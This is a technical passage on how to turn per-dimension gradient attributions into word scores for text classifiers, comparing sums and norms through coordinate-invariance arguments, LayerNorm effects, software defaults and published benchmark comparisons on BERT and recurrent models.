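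Coordinates can also change in scale. If someone multiplies the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and divides the matching weights by 10, the model's output stays the same and the first coordinate of the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its value. In the example, this gives *x* = (30, −1) and *g* = (0.1, 3).

| Reduction | Original axes | Rotated axes | First axis multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
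| Signed mean of *g* | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| L1 norm of *g* | 4.00 | 3.16 | 3.10 |
| L2 norm of *g* | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.00 |
| Sum of the products | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L2 norm of the products | 4.24 | 0.00 | 4.24 |

Rotating the embedding space does not change the L2 norm of the gradient, because rotation preserves lengths, but rescaling an axis can. Rescaling does not change the norm of the products, because each product stays the same, but rotation mixes the products and can change their norm. Both rotation and rescaling can change the signed mean and the L1 norm of the gradient.

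The dot product survives both, and in fact every invertible linear change of coordinates. Write *x* and *g* as rows, and let an invertible matrix *C* turn each embedding *x* into *xC*. To keep the output the same, the next weight matrix *W* becomes $C^{-1}W$. The gradient with respect to the new coordinates is $g(C^{-1})^\top$. The new dot product is

$$g(C^{-1})^\top (xC)^\top = g(C^{-1})^\top C^\top x^\top = g x^\top,$$

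which is the old one. Whatever *C* does to the embedding, the gradient undergoes the inverse change, and the two cancel.

Rescaling embedding dimensions can change the ranking of words as well as their scores. In the toy review, multiplying dimensions 1 and 3 by 10 lowers the L2 norm of the gradient to 0.95 for "dull", 0.72 for "but" and 1.08 for "charming". The word "but" drops from first place to last, although every review still gets the same prediction.

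Tests of explanations can depend on coordinates in the same way. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) examines a common test for images, which removes the highest-scoring pixels, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. The paper describes two examples from different classes that differ in several coordinates. The test has to remove all of these coordinates before a model confuses the examples. If the axes are rotated so that the examples differ in only one coordinate, removing that coordinate is enough. A test on text avoids this problem when it deletes whole tokens, but not when it deletes embedding dimensions.

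### Effects that cancel

The main complaint about sums is that large opposite scores cancel. A token with dimension scores of 3 and −3 gets the same token score as one with two zeros, though a reader may want to distinguish the two.

In the two-dimensional example, though, the difference came only from the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes turned the scores 3 and −3 into 0 and 0 without changing the model. If the model is linear, replacing this embedding with the zero vector changes the output by exactly 0. The sum of the scores equals that change, while their norm of 4.24 doesn't measure any effect of removing the word. When individual dimensions have no meaning of their own, scores that cancel are not evidence that the word pushes the output in two directions.

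The complaint that a sum hides offsetting effects is better founded when the directions have a meaning. A classifier might respond to both the intensity and the negativity of "dreadful", and these two effects could partly offset each other. The sum would still give the correct net score, but it would hide the separate effects, which a reader might want to see. A norm over the original dimensions would not reliably show them either. Showing them would require identifying the two directions, splitting $g \cdot x$ between them and reporting both parts.

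For some purposes the net score is what people need. Liu and Avci wanted to stop a toxicity classifier from treating words for identity groups as toxic. They trained it on Wikipedia discussion comments and added a penalty equal to the squared difference between such a word's integrated-gradients score and a target of zero. Because the score is a sum, the network could in principle have met the target with large dimension scores that cancelled, but the classifier still became fairer. The ordinary classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085, while the retrained one gave them 0.141 and 0.144. On a larger set of artificial sentences, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless text, rose from 0.885 to 0.952. Liu and Avci did not compare other reductions, so the experiment shows only that controlling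 the sum was sufficient here.

### Shifting every embedding

Adding the same vector *m* to every embedding changes the dot product, a weakness that the norms of the gradient do not share.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. A neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, where *w* contains its weights and *b* is a constant. If every input becomes $x + m$ and the constant becomes $b - w \cdot m$, the neuron's value, the network's output and the gradient all stay the same. But gradient times input multiplies that gradient by $x + m$, so the scores change. The researchers built two such networks, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and one for values from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly, and their gradients produced identical heat maps, but gradient times input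 produced different ones.

The shift is even easier to make in the many transformers that add a position embedding, a vector marking the token's place in the text, to each token embedding. Adding *m* to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves the vectors passed to the rest of the model unchanged, but it changes each token score by $g \cdot m$.

If *m* adds 1 to the second dimension, the scores in the toy review change from −1.20 to −0.40 for "dull", from +0.30 to −0.20 for "but", and from +0.80 to +1.80 for "charming". The score of "but" changes sign, although the model makes the same prediction for every possible review.

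This is consistent with the chain-rule derivation, which holds for each version of the model separately. In both versions, the embedding becomes the zero vector when a word indicator goes to zero, but after the shift the zero vector has a different position relative to the word embeddings. The dot product therefore depends on an unstated assumption about which vector represents a missing word.

The score can be fixed by choosing an explicit baseline embedding $x'$ and using $g \cdot (x - x')$. If $x'$ is itself a row of the embedding table, such as the embedding of a padding token, the shift adds *m* to both *x* and $x'$, so their difference does not change. Using the zero vector as $x'$ does not fix the problem, because the zero vector does not shift with the embeddings. With a baseline from the table, the score is also unchanged by any linear change of coordinates.

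Kindermans and colleagues found that such a repair can be incomplete for images. They gave integrated gradients a uniform baseline image made from the lowest pixel value in the data. When they lowered all pixels by 1, the baseline also dropped by 1 and the heat maps stayed the same. Then they added a checkerboard pattern to every image. A uniform baseline cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel, so the checkerboard appeared in the explanation. A baseline taken from the embedding table avoids this problem because its *d* numbers shift along with every other token's. The choice of token still affects the scores, and the shift argument gives no basis for choosing one.

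### Steps as large as a word

All five reductions use the gradient at the input, which describes small steps. Replacing one word with another is usually a large step.

In the toy review, the step from "dull" to "charming" is (−0.9, 1.9, 0.4, −0.9), which has a length of 2.32. The first-order estimate of its effect on the output is 2.71. If the output is a probability, this estimate must be wrong, because a probability can't rise by more than 1.

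The estimate can also be far too small. Suppose a classifier converts a raw value *z* into the probability $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the word "excellent" raises *z* from 0 to 4. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.98, but the curve is almost flat at *z* = 4, so gradient times input gives the word a score of only 0.07 instead of 0.48. The remedy is to explain *z* instead of the probability. Gradient times input then gives exactly 4 if *z* is linear in the embedding and zero when the embedding is zero, but in a deep network *z* is usually nonlinear too.

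A theorem connects the size of the error to the curvature of the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider every attribution method that satisfies three conditions. It must be complete. It must give zero to a feature that never affects the output. And its scores for a weighted sum of models must be the same weighted sum of its scores for the individual models. They show that, for a smooth model, the scores of any such method are

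$$\nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + r,$$

where $\nabla f(x_0)$ is the gradient at a chosen point, ⊙ stands for multiplication position by position, and *r* is a remainder. When all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the method reacts to changes in the model at a limited rate *L*, the length of *r* is at most *LdM*/2. *M* is the largest curvature of the model, and is zero when the model is linear.

For a nearly linear model, all these methods therefore give scores close to gradient times the difference from the baseline, and summing each method's scores over a token's dimensions gives nearly the same token scores. The guarantee weakens quickly as the curvature grows. The factor *d*/2 is already 384 for an input with 768 dimensions, and *d* counts the dimensions of all tokens together. When the bound is large, the actual error may still be small, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

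Taimeskhanov and Garreau take their result to mean that the three conditions are too restrictive, since any method that meets them may share the known faults of gradient times input. They keep only the third condition in their own framework. This is a reason not to treat completeness as proof of a good explanation, and so not to justify the sum by its total alone. The invariance of the dot product does not depend on completeness.

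The objection about large steps applies to the gradient, which is accurate only locally whether one takes a sum or a norm. Integrated gradients accounts for the whole distance from the baseline, and one can also sum its dimension scores. Another option is to replace the word and run the model again, which measures the effect of that replacement without a gradient.

### What common libraries compute

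Software can settle the choice of reduction without the user noticing. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, leaves this choice to the user in its basic gradient method, which returns a score for every dimension of each token's embedding when given embeddings as input. But by default, these scores are the absolute values of the gradients. In Captum's *attribution algorithms*, the developers describe gradients as the coefficients of a linear approximation of the model and take their absolute values as the importance of the features.

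With this default, summing a row of absolute values gives the L1 norm of the gradient, and averaging them gives that norm divided by *d*. A user who wants a signed mean has to turn off the absolute values first.

ferret, a library that compares explanations of text classifiers, sums over the embedding dimensions for all three of its gradient explanations. For its default, gradient times input, the result is the dot product. For integrated gradients it is the sum that preserves the total, with padding tokens as the baseline between the markers for the start and end of the text. If the user switches off multiplication by the input, ferret calls Captum's basic gradient method without changing its default. The same summing step then returns the L1 norm of the gradient, which can't be negative.

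Captum's text example, *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, also sums each token's scores, which it gets by applying integrated gradients to a sentiment classifier with 100-dimensional embeddings. It then computes the difference between the scores' total and the change in output, which should be zero under completeness; for "It was a fantastic performance !" it is 0.0006. But before displaying the token scores, the code divides them by their L2 norm across the sentence, so they no longer add up to the change in output and only their relative sizes within one text are meaningful. In the toy review, this turns −1.20, +0.30 and +0.80 into −0.81, +0.20 and +0.54. A review in which every score was ten times smaller would look the same. TextAttack, a library for testing text models with altered inputs, has an example that also sums the scores and divides them by their norm.

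Inseq's aggregation functions for text-generation models include a vector norm, which is the L2 norm by default. When Inseq merges several tokens into a longer span, by default it keeps the score with the largest absolute value, including its sign. Two tokens with scores of +0.5 and −0.4 would produce a span score of +0.5, whereas summing them would give +0.1.

Explanations of generated text have a further axis to reduce, because each output token has its own scores for the input. When explaining the log-probability of the output, Captum sums these scores over the output tokens to get one score per input feature for the whole sequence. Summing is appropriate because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

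The word "mean" can refer to different calculations in a paper or a program. Atanasova and colleagues use the same symbol, μ, for averages of plain gradients and of gradient times input. The average of gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the input, divided by *d*. The average of plain gradients is a mean of absolute values if Captum computed the gradients with its default setting.

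## What experiments found when the reductions were compared

The mathematical arguments support the sum, but norms did better in most published comparisons. Four studies from 2020 to 2022 compared the reductions directly, on BERT, two related multilingual models, and several recurrent and convolutional networks. None of these models has more than a few hundred million parameters, so these early results may not carry over to current language models.

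### Planted shortcuts

Testing an explanation would be easy if one knew which words the model had used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created this situation artificially. They used three collections of English texts with two labels each: short film-review sentences (SST2, 20 tokens on average), whole film reviews (IMDB, about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments that are either toxic or harmless. For each collection they did the following:

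1. They invented tokens that do not occur in the texts, such as "#0" and "#1", and a rule that links them to the labels.
2. They copied some of the texts, inserted the new tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. The copies made each collection 20% larger.
3. They trained one model on the enlarged collection and another on the original.
4. They ran both models on new texts that all contained the shortcut. The first model was right at least 99.7% of the time, while the second was right 50% of the time, which is chance.

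The first model must have used the planted tokens, because the rest of the text doesn't help predict these labels. A faithful explanation should rank those tokens at the top.

The simplest rule uses a single token, where "#0" means one label and "#1" the other. In the second rule, the indicator counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, both indicators appear and the first one determines the label. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. The last column of the table gives the range over the two-token rules in all three collections.

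| Model and reduction | SST2, one token | IMDB, one token | Toxicity, one token | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, L2 norm of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| BERT, signed mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 |
| BERT, sum of gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.31–0.58 |
| LSTM, L2 norm of the gradient | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.50–0.56 |
| LSTM, signed mean of the gradient | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
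| LSTM, sum of gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |

Which reduction worked better depended on the architecture. On BERT, the norm found nearly every planted token, while the sum missed about half of them. On the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text token by token, the sum found every single-token shortcut and did better than the norm in seven of the nine settings. The other two settings were on IMDB, where the two reductions tied for single tokens and the norm did better with the context rule (0.50 against 0.35). The L1 norm gave almost the same results as the L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections carry information past each layer, but they did not test this.

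Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for single-token shortcuts in SST2 with mean-reduced gradients and integrated gradients, and found them only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues use the table to attribute this low rate to the mean. That can be only part of the explanation, because the signed mean found 41% of shortcuts of the same kind in their own experiment.

An advantage of this design is that the right answer is known. Its main weakness is its small scale, since each result comes from one trained model and one run. The shortcuts are also unusually clear-cut. A real classifier relies on many words, some of which count against the prediction, and a method that finds one decisive token may still rank those words badly.

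### Translations of the same sentence

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested consistency instead. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. For a multilingual model, a sentence and its translation are similar inputs, and both are ordinary text, unlike a sentence with words deleted.

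Zaman and Belinkov trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained each model on English examples three times, with different random seeds. They then scored the words of each English example and of its Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations, and used alignment software to match words across languages. Where several foreign words correspond to one English word, they added the foreign scores, so they compared the score for "8pm" with the total for "20" and "Uhr". They measured agreement by the rank correlation between the two lists of scores, which is 1 if the words rank in the same order in both lists and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

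| Dimension scores | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.003 | 0.566 |
| The embedding itself, without a gradient | 0.555 | 0.697 |

The norm scores far higher than the mean in every row where the dimension scores come from a signed gradient. The third row differs because it averages absolute values.

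The last row considerably weakens the case for the norm. Scoring each word by the length of its embedding, which is the same whatever the model predicts, reaches 0.697, only 0.023 below the best method. On mBERT alone, the gap is less than 0.01. A word and its translation may tend to have embeddings of similar relative length, perhaps because both are common or both are rare. The norm of gradient times input also depends on the lengths of the embeddings, so much of its 0.720 could come from this similarity.

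This limitation applies to consistency tests in general. They can expose a problem when an explanation changes between equivalent inputs, but an explanation may also pass because it doesn't depend on the model. Random alignments brought the correlations close to zero, which shows that the test depends on matching the right words, but not that the explanations contain information about the prediction.

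Low correlations are also ambiguous, because the model may process the translation differently. Averaged over all methods, the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.41 for the four main languages, but only 0.14 for Thai, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.27 for Swahili, on which the models were also less accurate. A faithful explanation would reflect such differences, which is why Zaman and Belinkov chose the four main languages.

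### Removing words

Zaman and Belinkov also ran the usual deletion tests on the English examples. They removed the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted probability (comprehensiveness). With gradient times input, the drop was 0.295 for the mean and 0.315 for the L2 norm. The norm was ahead on mBERT (0.314 against 0.266), but the mean was slightly ahead on XLM-R (0.323 against 0.316). When they explained the model's error instead of its top prediction, the mean was ahead overall (0.307 against 0.298).

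Across all methods, the standard deviation of the results was 0.25 in the translation test and only 0.01 in this one. Zaman and Belinkov think the damaged sentences add so much noise that the differences between methods disappear. The length of the embedding, which has nothing to do with the prediction, scored 0.311, close to the best result of 0.316, so this version of the test hardly distinguishes it from explanations of the prediction.

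The reductions differed much more clearly in the deletion test by Atanasova and colleagues. They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest scores, and summarised the model's performance across these levels in one number. A lower number means that performance fell sooner, so the explanation had put more important words first. They trained five copies each of BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM on three tasks: the inference task, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. Each cell gives the result for gradient times input reduced by the mean, then by the L2 norm.

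| Model | Inference | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.0 / 37.1 | 64.5 / 50.2 | 55.5 / 37.0 |
| CNN | 47.1 / 31.6 | 62.1 / 49.2 | 64.5 / 35.9 |
| LSTM | 49.5 / 38.0 | 43.6 / 36.0 | 48.7 / 36.8 |
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The norm is better than the mean in all nine comparisons. On BERT, masking words in the order given by the mean is no more effective than masking them at random. The same is true of the norm on BERT for the film reviews, which average 835 tokens.

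Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the mean does badly because averaging so many values smooths out the differences. Averaging cannot be the whole cause, because dividing every token's sum by the same *d* doesn't change the ranking. Their results for plain gradients support this. The mean and the norm differ there by less than one point in every case, apparently because both start from absolute values. The mean's poor results for gradient times input in this test must therefore come from adding positive and negative scores, not from the averaging afterwards.

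Both studies also compared the scores with words that people had highlighted as the reasons for a label. In Zaman and Belinkov's experiment, average precision, which is 1 if all highlighted words rank above all others, was 0.395 for the mean of gradient times input and 0.651 for the norm. Embedding length reached only 0.437, so here the norm's advantage does depend on the gradient. Atanasova and colleagues found the norm ahead in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was the CNN on film reviews, where the mean scored 0.121 and the norm 0.113. These figures measure plausibility. They are evidence about what the models used only to the extent that the models use the same words as people.

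### Tests that need a sign

The sum's best results on a transformer come from Ding and Koehn's grammar test. In this test, the highest-scoring noun should agree in number with the verb the language model chooses, even when that verb is wrong. A similar test uses pronouns and the gender of the people mentioned.

Ding and Koehn used plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input 30 times and averages the resulting gradients. The table shows the share of cases that passed for their largest transformer. The verb cases came from newspaper sentences and constructed sentences, and the pronoun cases came from longer documents and constructed sentences.

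| Gradient and reduction | Verbs, newspaper | Verbs, constructed | Pronouns, documents | Pronouns, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, sum | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Plain, norm | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad, sum | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| SmoothGrad, norm | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Ding and Koehn repeated the experiment with two recurrent networks, giving twelve comparisons for each kind of gradient. With SmoothGrad, the sum did better than the norm in all twelve. With plain gradients, the norm did better in eight, so their remark that the norm performs "much worse" holds only for the smoothed version. Smoothing greatly improved most of the sums but did little for the norms. This suggests that the sum is more sensitive to noise in the gradient, which can easily flip the sign of a small total.

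On constructed verbs, the smoothed norm passed in 27% of cases when the LSTM chose the correct verb and in 96% when it chose the wrong one. The sum passed in 95% of cases either way. A rule that picks the noun nearest to the verb would pass in 14% and 86% of cases respectively, because these sentences usually place a misleading noun close to the verb. The norm evidently gives that noun a high score whichever verb the LSTM chooses. The noun may well influence the model in both situations, but a norm doesn't show which verb the noun favours.

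Atanasova and colleagues ran another test in which keeping the signs should help. They tried to predict the model's confidence from the difference between the scores for the predicted label and those for the other labels. On the CNN, gradient times input had a lower average error with the mean than with the norm on all three tasks: 0.110 against 0.140 for inference, 0.071 against 0.130 for film reviews, and 0.090 against 0.114 for tweets. On BERT the two reductions were practically equal, although the mean did worse than the norm on the same models in the masking test.

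### Signed scores that need no reduction

A norm and a sum combine the dimensions differently, and only the sum can be negative. Signed scores may do badly in some of these tests for reasons unrelated to embedding dimensions. Occlusion, the Shapley value and LIME allow a check, because they can produce one signed score per word directly. The table gives the results for BERT and its multilingual relatives. Its columns show, in order, the precision for one planted token in SST2, the correlation between translations, the agreement with highlighted words in Zaman and Belinkov's experiment, and the masking result for the inference task, where lower is better.

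| Word scores | Planted token | Translations | Highlights | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.566 | 0.653 | 38.0 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | – | 0.720 | 0.651 | 37.1 |
| Gradient times input, sum or mean | 0.29 | 0.059 | 0.395 | 57.0 |
| Occlusion | – | 0.148 | 0.547 | 55.2 |
| Shapley value (sampled) | – | 0.228 | 0.522 | 56.1 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.042 | 0.407 | 48.1 |

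In the last three columns, every signed method scores worse than both norms, even those that do not use embedding dimensions. Occlusion, for example, removes a word and records the effect, but masking words in the order it ranks them is hardly better than masking at random. Summing dimension scores therefore cannot be the only reason gradient times input does badly in these columns.

Part of the difference comes from what the tests measure. An annotator who highlights words for a contradiction may mark a word that matters to the comparison of the two sentences, even if it pushes this model towards another label. A signed ranking puts such a word at the bottom, while a norm can put it near the top. A small change in a score close to zero can also move a word across the middle of a signed ranking. In the toy review, the sum ranks "dull" last, although it has the largest effect of the three.

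Masking, by contrast, calls for signed scores, because removing a word that counts against the prediction strengthens the prediction. Accurate signed scores should therefore make the model fail sooner than accurate unsigned ones. Occlusion's poor result is more likely due to confident models, whose output barely changes when one word is removed. Atanasova and colleagues note that BERT's confidence was always very high. The changes in output are then tiny, and ranking words by them may mean little once many words are gone. Sampling also adds noise. Zaman and Belinkov used only 50 altered inputs for LIME and 25 samples for the Shapley value. Bastings and colleagues found that going from 100 altered inputs to 1,000 raised LIME's precision for one planted token in the toxicity data from 0.67 to 0.98.

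The planted tokens favour the predicted label by design, so a signed method has no disadvantage, and LIME finds 98% of them in SST2. The sum's 0.29 on the same BERT model is therefore a failure of gradient times input itself. Ranking words by the absolute value of the sum would help separate the effect of the sign from the effect of summing the dimensions, because it removes the sign only after the dimensions are added up. None of the four studies includes this experiment.

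### Tests that delete in proportion to the score

The masking and deletion tests above remove the same share of tokens for every method. A softer test could instead remove each token with a probability that grows with its score. The toy review shows a further reason why comparing signed with unsigned scores would then be unfair.

If the test sets negative scores to zero, divides the rest by the largest, and removes each token with the resulting probability, the sums −1.20, +0.30 and +0.80 become 0, 0.38 and 1, and the test removes 1.4 of the three tokens on average. The norms of the products, 0.88, 0.33 and 0.99, become 0.89, 0.33 and 1, so it removes 2.2 on average. Removing more text usually changes the output more, so the norm can get a better result without ranking the tokens better. The norm also benefits if the test instead keeps tokens with these probabilities and measures how little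 the output changes, because more of the text is left.

One can correct for this by rescaling each method's probabilities until the expected number of removed tokens is equal. But the negative scores still need a rule, and each available rule changes what the test measures. Setting them to zero treats "dull" as irrelevant. Taking absolute values makes the signed method unsigned. Raising all scores until the lowest is zero keeps the order but ranks "dull" below "but". A comparison is easier to interpret if it tests separately which words support the prediction and which words matter in either direction. Signed scores can be compared with each other on the first question, and the absolute value of a sum can be compared with a norm on the second.

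### Embeddings that enter layer normalisation directly

The sum's failure on BERT has a possible mathematical explanation. BERT adds three vectors for each token: its own embedding, a position embedding and an embedding that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to. It then applies LayerNorm to the total before doing anything else. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If *x* is the vector that enters LayerNorm and *c* is a positive number, multiplying *x* by *c* makes both the centred coordinates and the standard deviation *c* times as large. The factor cancels, and the result is the same as before. This has a direct consequence for the sum:

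1. The output does not depend on the length of *x*, so $f(cx) = f(x)$ for every $c > 0$.
2. By the chain rule, the derivative of $f(cx)$ with respect to *c*, taken at $c = 1$, is $g \cdot x$.
3. A quantity that does not change with *c* has a derivative of zero, so $g \cdot x = 0$.

Gradient times input, summed over a token's embedding dimensions, estimates how the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero. In this model the output doesn't change until the embedding is exactly zero, so every token gets a score of zero, however much the prediction depends on it. The products for individual dimensions can still be large, and taking a norm keeps them from cancelling out.

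The result is slightly different if the software takes the gradient at the token's own embedding *e*. Let *p* be the sum of the position and sentence-marker vectors. Then $g \cdot (e + p) = 0$, so $g \cdot e = -\,g \cdot p$. The token's score need not be zero, but it is always the negative of the combined score for its position and sentence marker. If "charming" is the third word of the first sentence and scores +0.80, its position and sentence marker together score −0.80. Such a score describes the balance between the word and its position more than the importance of the word.

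Integrated gradients with a zero baseline has the same problem. When all the vectors shrink to a fraction *t* of their length, the output stays the same and the gradient becomes 1/*t* times as large. The gradient at every step along the path is therefore the gradient at the input multiplied by a factor that all tokens share, so the scores are again zero. In practice, rounding and the tiny constant that LayerNorm includes to avoid dividing by zero leave small remainders. The remainder from that constant also grows by nearly the same factor for every token as the vectors shrink. To the extent that this remainder determines the ranking, gradient times input and integrated gradients should rank the tokens in the same order.

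Bastings and colleagues' results fit this prediction closely. On BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients have the same precision to two decimal places in all nine settings, whether integrated gradients takes 100 steps or 1,000. Their mean ranks, which measure how far down the list one has to go to find all the planted tokens, differ by at most one place. On the LSTM, the methods differ. With the context rule, for example, gradient times input has a precision of 0.35 on IMDB and 0.68 on the toxicity data, while integrated gradients has 0.67 and 0.95.

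The match is indirect evidence, however, because Bastings and colleagues describe the inputs only as token embeddings, without specifying whether these already include the position embeddings or have passed through LayerNorm. The derivation predicts identical rankings only for the vectors that enter LayerNorm. It gives no reason for the two methods to agree if the gradients are taken at the token's own embedding or after LayerNorm.

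A different baseline should help, because $x - x'$ is then no longer just a change in length. With the embedding of BERT's mask token as the baseline, and with the raw output instead of the probability, the precision of integrated gradients for single tokens rose from 0.29 to 0.71 on SST2, from 0.59 to 0.99 on IMDB and from 0.41 to 0.69 on the toxicity data. Only the IMDB result matched the gradient norm, which reached 0.99 in all three collections, and the improvement was smaller for some two-token rules. A nonzero baseline is not sufficient by itself, since a padding token gave 0.79, 0.28 and 0.36 on the same collections.

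The same account helps explain the results for the signed mean of the gradient, which is zero in any model that applies LayerNorm to its embeddings first. The remaining rounding error should be larger for tokens with large gradients, but its sign should be arbitrary. A decisive token would then rank sometimes at the very top and sometimes at the very bottom, which appears to be what happened. For one planted token in IMDB, the signed mean ranked it first in 41% of reviews, yet its mean rank was 132. Its average rank in the other 59% must have been about 223, which is close to the bottom in reviews of some 200 words. The sum of gradient times input shows the same pattern. It ranked the token first in 59% of reviews and at about 257 on average in the others.

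Zaman and Belinkov's results for guided backpropagation are also consistent with this. That method only changes how gradients pass through ReLU activation functions, which mBERT and XLM-R do not use in their layers, so on these models it is the same as the ordinary gradient. This is why its L2 norm gives exactly the same 0.566 as the absolute gradient. Its mean is therefore the signed mean, which has a correlation of 0.003 between translations, as one would expect from rounding errors.

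LayerNorm cannot explain the whole gap between the norm and the mean. The norm also beat the mean in all six masking comparisons on Atanasova and colleagues' CNN and LSTM, which have no LayerNorm in their description. In the inference task, however, the mean did better on these two models than on BERT. It scored 47.1 and 49.5 on them, against 56.1 for a random order, while its 57.0 on BERT was no better than random. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as noisy gradients or steps too large for a first-order estimate.

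The derivation also does not extend automatically to newer models. In many current language models, each layer normalises its own input, while the embedding continues along the residual stream without normalisation. Making the embedding longer then gives it more weight relative to what the layers add, which can change the output, so $g \cdot x$ need not be zero. A user can check a particular model by doubling one token's vector at a time, at the point where the software takes the gradient, and rerunning the model. If the output stays the same for every token, the sum cannot measure a token's importance at that point in the network, and gradient times input needs either an explicit baseline or a gradient taken somewhere else.

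## When the scores belong to a whole document's vector

The experiments so far compared ways to reduce a table with one row of scores per token. An attribution for a document vector has only one row, whose scores apply to the whole text. Zhao and colleagues at Wells Fargo wrote in 2020 that one needs to map such scores back to words, and that "there is no theoretical support for that".

Zhao and colleagues had in mind a setup where someone uses word embeddings to turn a document into one vector, then applies LIME or SHAP (a family of methods that approximate Shapley values) to the model that takes this vector as input. The scores refer to positions in the vector. They describe mapping these scores back to words as a projection from a low-dimensional space to a high-dimensional one, presumably from a hundred or so dimensions to a vocabulary of many thousands. They give neither a proof nor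 a reference. The remark does not apply to gradients taken at the token embeddings, where each score already belongs to a particular token.

The main obstacle is that every word in a document contributes to every dimension of its vector. The size of the vocabulary is a smaller obstacle, because an explanation only needs scores for the words in the text. With a 20-word review and a 100-dimensional vector, there are fewer words to score than dimensions.

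### Many word scores fit the same dimension scores

Suppose a simpler classifier averages the embeddings of the three words in "dull but charming", multiplies the four dimensions of the average by the weights −3, 6, 6 and −3, and adds the products. The products are −0.2, +0.2, +1.0 and +0.1, so the raw output is 1.1. With a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give these four products as the dimension scores.

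Any three scores for "dull", "but" and "charming" that add up to 1.1 are consistent with these four numbers. For example, the scores could be 0, 1.1 and 0, or −2.5, −0.3 and +3.9.

This holds for any number of words and dimensions. Let $s_j$ be the *d* dimension scores and *S* their total. Choose any *n* word scores $t_i$ with the same total, and fill a table with

$$T_{ij} = \frac{t_i}{d} + \frac{s_j}{n} - \frac{S}{nd}.$$

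Row *i* adds up to $t_i$ and column *j* adds up to $s_j$. Any word scores with the right total therefore belong to some table that has exactly the observed dimension scores, so the dimension scores determine only the total of the word scores.

On this reading, Zhao and colleagues were right. But a user often knows more than the *d* scores, such as how the system built the vector from the words and how the classifier uses it.

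### Averages with a linear classifier

If the document vector is the average of *n* word embeddings $e_i$, and the classifier is linear with weights *w* and intercept *b*, the raw output is

$$b + w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i = b + \sum_i \frac{w \cdot e_i}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is a sum over words. Each word's share is $w \cdot e_i / n$, and the intercept is not part of any word's share. The following table applies this to the simple classifier. An attribution on the document vector returns only the last row.

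| Token | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.5 | −2.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| but | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| charming | +0.4 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +3.9 |
| Document | −0.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, turned this identity into an explanation method called SMER. They averaged the 100-dimensional Word2vec embeddings of the words in each abstract of COVID-19 research, then used logistic regression to classify the abstract as likely or unlikely to be highly cited. SMER scores a word by running the trained classifier on a document containing only that word. They prove that the raw output for an abstract is exactly the average of the raw outputs for its words. Each word's output includes the same intercept, so averaging over the *n* words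 leaves the intercept unchanged.

The equality holds for raw outputs, but SMER's scores are probabilities. In the toy review, the one-word documents have raw outputs of −7.5, −0.9 and 11.7, or probabilities of 0.001, 0.289 and almost 1. These probabilities average 0.43, but the classifier gives the whole review a probability of 0.75. Using probabilities doesn't change the ranking of the words.

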